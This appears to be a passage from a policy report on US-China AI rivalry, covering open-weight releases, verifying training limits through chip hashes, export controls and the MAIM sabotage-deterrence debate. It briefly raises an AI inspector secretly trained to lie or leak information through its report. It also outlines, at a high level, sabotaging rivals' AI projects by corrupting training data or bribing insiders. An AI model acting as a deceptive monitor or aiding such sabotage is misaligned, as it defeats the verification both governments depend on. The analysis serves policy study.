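Most leading Chinese developers have accepted the opposite bargain. They publish the weights of their best models, giving up secrecy in exchange for users.

A follower loses less than a leader would when its research gets out. A leak helps a rival only if it contains something the rival doesn't already know, and a model six months behind the frontier mostly contains things that American developers have already worked out. There are exceptions, such as DeepSeek's methods for saving computing power, which American companies studied.

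Open release also suits companies that are short of chips. Anyone who downloads a model runs it on their own hardware, so its developer can win millions of users abroad without building data centres for them. A foreign bank that won't send its customers' data to China can run a Chinese model on its own computers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that keeping a model closed protects a company only temporarily when technology is changing fast, and that publishing helps it attract talented people.

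Open release was never universal among Chinese AI companies. In 2025, Alibaba released many of its Qwen models but sold the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service, and ByteDance kept its leading models closed. Baidu, whose founder had defended closed models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family that year after DeepSeek's success.

Open release was still the norm among the leading Chinese developers in late 2026, but their reasons for it could weaken. Companies with shareholders may want customers to pay, and a developer that overtook its American rivals would, by releasing its models openly, give them capabilities they lacked. A sudden end to open releases could mean that Beijing had begun a sprint or, just as easily, that several companies needed revenue.

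### Inspection exposes what it checks

Secrecy also makes it harder for states to agree on restraint. If Anthropic and DeepSeek each promised to postpone a training run, Beijing couldn't confirm that Anthropic had done so, and Washington couldn't confirm it of DeepSeek. Inspectors could check, but they would need to see some of what each side is trying to hide.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspection has to reveal enough to assure a rival that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that the rival learns how to attack or overtake it. For many weapons, no level of inspection meets both conditions.

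Suppose an agreement would benefit each state by 20 units, before subtracting the harm from inspection, and the rival will sign only if inspectors can see at least 60 per cent of the state's programme. Suppose also that the harm is proportional to the share of the programme exposed. If full exposure would do 25 units of harm, the inspection does 15 and the state gains 5 by signing. If full exposure would do 50 units of harm, the same inspection does 30 and the state refuses, even if both governments sincerely want to stop and would keep their word.

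One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors looking for banned weapons had to visit sites that also protected Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence used the inspections to spy on his security services. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of those services' buildings. Iraq had by then destroyed most of its banned weapons, but it could not prove this without revealing targets to its enemies.

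During the Cold War, the superpowers agreed to limit things that each could count without learning much else about the other's weapons. Their 1972 agreement covered missile launchers, which satellites could see. Later treaties let inspectors count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design.

AI is a harder case than nuclear weapons because an inspector could carry out a model's weights in a pocket, but not a warhead's design. Vaynman and Volpe also point out that civilian and military uses of AI are closely integrated. This makes exposure more damaging, since someone inspecting a data centre for forbidden training might also see commercial secrets and work for the armed forces.

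### Checking the chips without seeing the model

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training without revealing the weights. Each chip would occasionally record a hash of the weights it was working on. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. The code changes if the file is altered, but it can't be used to rebuild the file. The developer would also keep a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the model.

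Inspectors would then choose some chips at random, read the codes and ask the developer which recorded run each code came from. To check that the record was accurate, a computer that both sides trusted would repeat a short stretch of the training and compare the results. The inspectors would learn whether the developer had kept to the training limit without taking a copy of the model.

They would not have to check every chip. If a share f of the chips has done hidden training, the chance of catching at least one in a random sample of n is

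1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting cheating, inspectors need to sample about 300 chips if one in a hundred is in violation, and about 3,000 if one in a thousand is.

Simpler checks would reveal even less. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a known location, because the delay limits how far away it can be, but this does not reveal what the chip is doing. Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could answer customers' questions but the groups could not easily train one huge model together. That restriction would get in the way of some legitimate work.

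No one has yet shown that any of these methods can satisfy two hostile governments. The state being inspected would have the chips in its own buildings for months, where skilled engineers could tamper with them. Random sampling covers only the chips that inspectors know about, so it would miss a secret data centre. Rounding can make a repeated stretch of training give slightly different results, which inspectors would have to distinguish from cheating. Newer training methods make inspection harder still, because they have a model attempt many problems and reward its successes, and most of that computing looks like ordinary use.

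The two governments would also have to trust whoever made the checking devices. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chips, including possible hidden tracking or remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Beijing is unlikely to accept an American-designed monitoring chip on Washington's word, and Washington would be equally suspicious of a Chinese one.

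Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help monitor arms-control agreements. An AI inspector might examine a developer's secrets, report only whether it found a violation, and then be erased. But each side would need to know that the other had not trained the inspector to lie or smuggle information out in its report, and researchers can't yet guarantee this for any frontier model. The two countries could start with a joint trial of the simpler checks on a few hundred old chips, which would expose little of value and let each side's engineers try to cheat.

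## What a state may do when it expects to lose

A government that fears falling behind in AI, and can't check whether its rival has slowed down, may try to stop the rival as well as speed up its own work. The mildest way is to withhold parts that the rival needs, and the most severe is to destroy its data centres with missiles.

### Why the stronger side's promises may not help

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so two hostile governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon (1995) argued that one reason they sometimes can't is the commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise not to exploit its new strength, but nothing will make it keep the promise later. The other state may therefore attack before its rival grows stronger.

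Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning everything, and each would lose 100 to the fighting, whether it won or not. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = 400 to each state. An equal split for ten years would give each 500, so both should prefer peace.

Now suppose that a year from now, one state's AI will cut the other's chance of winning a war to 10 per cent. Fighting would then be worth 0.1 × 900 − 100 = −10 to the weaker state, so it would have to give way to any demand. Even if the rising state handed over the whole 100 in the first year, waiting would be worth only 100 to the weaker state, while fighting at once would be worth 400. The rising state would promise an equal split, but the weaker one has no reason to believe it.

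Robert Powell (2006) showed that the risk of war arises when power shifts too far and too fast for today's concessions to make up for it. In the example, the first year's 100 can make up for a fall in the weaker state's chance of winning from 50 to about 44 per cent, but not for a larger fall. If war cost each side more than 400, as it might between nuclear powers, the weaker state would do better to take the first year's 100 and submit. But a state can attack an AI project without starting a full war, and that may cost far less.

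Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) pointed out that a state chooses whether to start a project that would make it stronger. If its rival can see the project and would attack to stop it, the state has little reason to begin, and there is no war. If the project would barely change the balance of power, it isn't worth attacking. War becomes likely when the shift in power would be large and the project is hard to see. One government may then gamble on building in secret, and the other may attack on suspicion, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

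Suppose a state's secret project would do 300 units of harm to a rival if it succeeded, and the rival would lose 60 units by attacking to stop it. Attacking is worthwhile for the rival once it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the project exists. A government that acted at that threshold would be attacking over a project that did not exist four times out of five. AI could create this danger because it might greatly change the balance of power and much of the work is invisible from outside.

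In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that how a state responds to falling behind depends more on whether its leaders believe AI would bring a decisive advantage than on whether it would, which many researchers doubt. He also warns against assuming that China wants to attack. Its leaders may be content to finish second, spy on American research and put the results to better use, in which case an attack would destroy what they hoped to copy. They may also doubt that Washington could control a powerful AI built by a private company.

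### Cutting off the rival's chips

The state that is ahead can also try to slow its rival. The United States leads in AI, but its officials fear losing that lead and have intermittently tightened controls on chip exports to China since October 2022. Until November 2026, the controls applied to buying chips but not to renting them.

On 16 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on renting remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a large amount of computing to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

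The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chinese engineers rented 300 servers in Malaysia in 2025, which probably held more than three times that many chips, since such a server usually has eight.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. A foreign data centre operator needs American permission to start renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on, though shipments to American companies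 there are exempt. Officials will judge applications to supply the data centres case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

In the same rule, Washington became stricter about computing power but formally withdrew an export control on model weights, the part of a model that is easiest to copy. It had never enforced that control.

| How a Chinese company might get computing power | Position in late 2026 |
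|---|---|
| Buy Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell line | American ban |
| Buy the older H200 | Washington approved sales in January; Beijing told companies to hold off |
| Buy gaming graphics cards just below the limits | Legal; Chinese firms bought more than a million in 2026 |
| Rent chips abroad | No licence needed up to the equivalent of about 750 H200s |
| Smuggle chips | Illegal; one network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth |
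| Use Chinese-made chips | Legal, but China lacks the best machines and enough fast memory |

Export controls seem to hold China back where officials enforce them. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits for exporting AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. China has also struggled to make its own replacements. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026 and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

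The new rule may still add little to the American lead. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months, as estimated earlier, losing a quarter of it would set China back by about 1.3 months, and losing a third by about 1.9. The setback could be larger if Chinese developers mainly use rented chips to train their best models, or smaller if they spread their rentals over many unconnected data centres, each below the threshold.

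Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, argues that chip sales keep Chinese developers on American technology. If he is right, refusing to sell pushes them towards Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* reports that analysts expect Beijing and Chinese firms to keep investing heavily in domestic chips. But Beijing's response to the H200 offer suggests that it wants its own supply whether or not Americans are willing to sell. Nobody can observe how fast the Chinese industry would have grown without the controls.

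The controls probably gain the United States some time now but make China more self-sufficient later. That is a good trade for a government that expects the most important advances within a few years, but a poor one if they are decades away. Trump seems to see the restrictions as a way to keep China a few years behind. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he told Fox News that Nvidia might be allowed to sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, after newer designs had overtaken them.

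China can withhold supplies too. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the rule came out, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China has previously restricted sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and a truce over its rare-earth exports expires on 10 January 2027. If the chip controls widen the American lead, they will also enlarge the shift in power that China has reason to fear.

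### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that can neither keep up nor cut off its rival's supplies might damage the rival's project instead. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any superpower that attacked could expect its own destruction. Their argument runs as follows:

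1. A state with vastly more powerful AI threatens its rivals' survival, because it may use the AI against them or lose control of it.
2. Rivals can find a project that aims at such AI and disable it fairly easily.
3. The state running the project can't protect it at an acceptable cost.
4. Each state therefore expects its rivals to wreck any bid for dominance, so it has no reason to make one.

A state that expects to lose could attack a rival's AI projects in many ways. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one unknown flaw in iPhones, or in the messaging program Slack, would let spies watch the projects at most AI companies. Saboteurs could then bribe insiders, corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so the developer might blame a poor result on bad luck. If secret methods failed, the state could openly attack the data centre's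 cooling or power supply, and after that it could use missiles.

Burying the data centre would offer limited protection. It could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike before the site was finished.

Hendrycks and colleagues say the United States and China are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want both governments to spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary consumer service by mistake. They see the standoff as temporary and think it would give states a reason to develop better ways of checking on each other.

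It isn't clear what would justify an attack. AI improves a little with each release, and a company can use the same chips to answer customers and to train a dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully automated AI research, rather than today's AI-assisted research, but a developer could approach full automation gradually, by automating one task after another. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume on the AGI race, thinks a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do is more dangerous than the arrival of powerful AI. Inspections might shorten that period, though they have their own difficulties.

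A developer could also spread its work over many sites, so that losing one would slow the project without ending it. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by saying that most AI computing takes place in large data centres that satellites can easily find. An attack on the developer's code could also affect every site that used it.

Sabotage might start a war. Mueller notes that a victim may not know whom to blame for a covert attack, so the threat of retaliation does little to prevent one. The same secrecy weakens MAIM, because a developer that mistakes sabotage for bad luck may be delayed but won't be discouraged from trying again. If the developer recognises the attack, its government may be deterred or may retaliate. A government that expects sabotage may also blame a rival for an ordinary failure. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to make its readiness to attack widely known,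 and they think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Clear warnings could prevent some misunderstandings, but the victim might still refuse to accept the loss.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence can't work when the winner takes everything. Both states share the risk of catastrophe, but only the winner gets the prize, so each has a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other does. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth V if nobody sabotages it. If m is the chance that sabotage succeeds, the project isn't worth starting when

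(1 − m)V < 10

If a government values the prize at V = 40, sabotage must succeed more than 75 per cent of the time to deter its project. The threshold rises to about 94 per cent at V = 160 and 99 per cent at V = 1,000. A government that thinks the prize is enormous will therefore go ahead even if it has only a very small chance of getting past the saboteurs.

This doesn't quite refute MAIM, because MAIM relies on preventing victory rather than punishing the winner. The size of the prize would make no difference if sabotage always worked, but it usually only causes a delay, because a developer can return to an earlier copy of its model, repair the damage and resume. A rival whose sabotage worked nine times out of ten would have only a 35 per cent chance of stopping ten attempts in a row.

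There is also little sign that the threat of sabotage restrains anyone today. Leading American companies openly pursue superintelligence, and no government appears to have publicly accused another of sabotaging the training of a frontier model. China may have acted in secret, but it may also doubt the danger or prefer to copy what American companies build.

### Security that keeps out saboteurs

A saboteur needs much the same access as a thief. An intruder who can copy a model's weights may also be able to alter them, and one who can read a company's messages can learn both its methods and its progress. A developer that reached SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, would protect its secrets from China. It would also shut out spies who might have reported that a project was harmless, and hackers who could have stopped a dangerous one without violence.

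Hendrycks and colleagues accept this trade-off. They want American developers to guard against terrorists and employees who might release model weights on principle, but they advise against trying to keep out a superpower. They think the attempt would take years, drive away talented Chinese researchers and make an attack more likely.

How a rival responds to better security depends on how much it fears second place. Suppose China expects to lose 300 units of value if an American project succeeds. It could stop the project by hacking, which would lose it 60 units, or with missiles, which would lose it 1,000. China would choose hacking. If better security made hacking impossible, China would do nothing, because it would lose more by using missiles than by letting the project succeed. But if it expected to lose 1,500 units from the project's success and could not hack, missiles would become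 worthwhile. Strong security therefore protects a leader whose rival considers second place bad but tolerable, and may endanger a leader whose rival thinks second place would be fatal.

A company would probably struggle to follow this advice. Any flaw it leaves open for Chinese intelligence is also open to any criminal who finds it. Weak security also lets China steal the model, which might reassure Beijing by making the coming shift in power smaller, but would take away much of the United States' lead. If the security ratings reported in December are right, OpenAI and Anthropic are still exposed to both theft and sabotage by a determined state. Governments could partly reconcile security with reassurance by protecting the model weights while letting inspectors count the chips.

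### Promises that cost something

Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack: protect the project, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival. Protection is expensive and an attacker can look for the weak points that remain, while threats do little against attackers whom nobody can identify. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) therefore ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so.

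They see two obstacles to making a promise credible. The penalty for breaking it may look large today but trivial to a government that has become far richer and stronger. The government's intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or because great power tempts the current ones. China could therefore believe that a promise was sincere and still doubt that it would last.

The United States can't prove its restraint to China by giving something up in advance. Suppose China will attack unless the United States first sacrifices resources worth m. Let c be what the United States would lose in that war, and V what an aggressive American government would gain by dominating China later. A restrained government will make the sacrifice to avoid the war if m is less than c. An aggressive one will make it if m is less than c + V, because it also keeps its chance to dominate. With c =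 50 and V = 100, the restrained government would give up as much as 50 and the aggressive one as much as 150. The aggressive government can therefore match any sacrifice a restrained one would make, so the sacrifice doesn't show China which kind of government it faces.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the United States would lose at least V by dominating China, even an aggressive government has nothing to gain from it, so China wouldn't need to know which kind of government it faced. But a large enough penalty is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and foreign disapproval would matter little to a state that could dominate everyone else.

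Patell and Guest suggest placing a large number of American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American developers would use them remotely, and the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Unlike a deposit of money, the chips could stay there indefinitely, so the United States couldn't wait for a refund and then attack. The United States might still recapture them by force, or decide that domination was worth more than the chips.

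Another proposal is to build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, or that switch off when they enter a rival's territory. China would need to be sure that nobody could trick or alter these weapons, and that the United States had no large arsenal without such limits. Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and think Washington is very unlikely to accept them today.

Some other proposed measures, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, need no new technology. The wording of such a law would matter, because an earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and could have missed a quick attack by autonomous weapons. Developers could also train their models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, but that training isn't reliable, and anyone who holds the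 weights can cheaply undo it.

These measures could be enough if China is unsure how much danger it faces. Suppose it sees a 40 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get one first, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to dominate China. The combined chance is about 14 per cent. If China would attack only when the combined chance was above 10 per cent, lowering the last figure to 40 per cent would prevent the attack, because the combined chance would fall to 9.6 per cent. The reassurance might only need to be temporary, since China may expect to catch up.

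Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, defending MAIM in 2025, wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that this leaves out the possibility of earning trust. They admit that it would be very hard to reassure a rival certain that the United States both would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it.

Washington's talk of global dominance in AI makes it harder to reassure Beijing, but dropping the phrase would be so easy that it would be little evidence of good intentions. Regular talks between the two governments can't prove good intentions either, but they would give Beijing a better chance of noticing if Washington's intentions changed.
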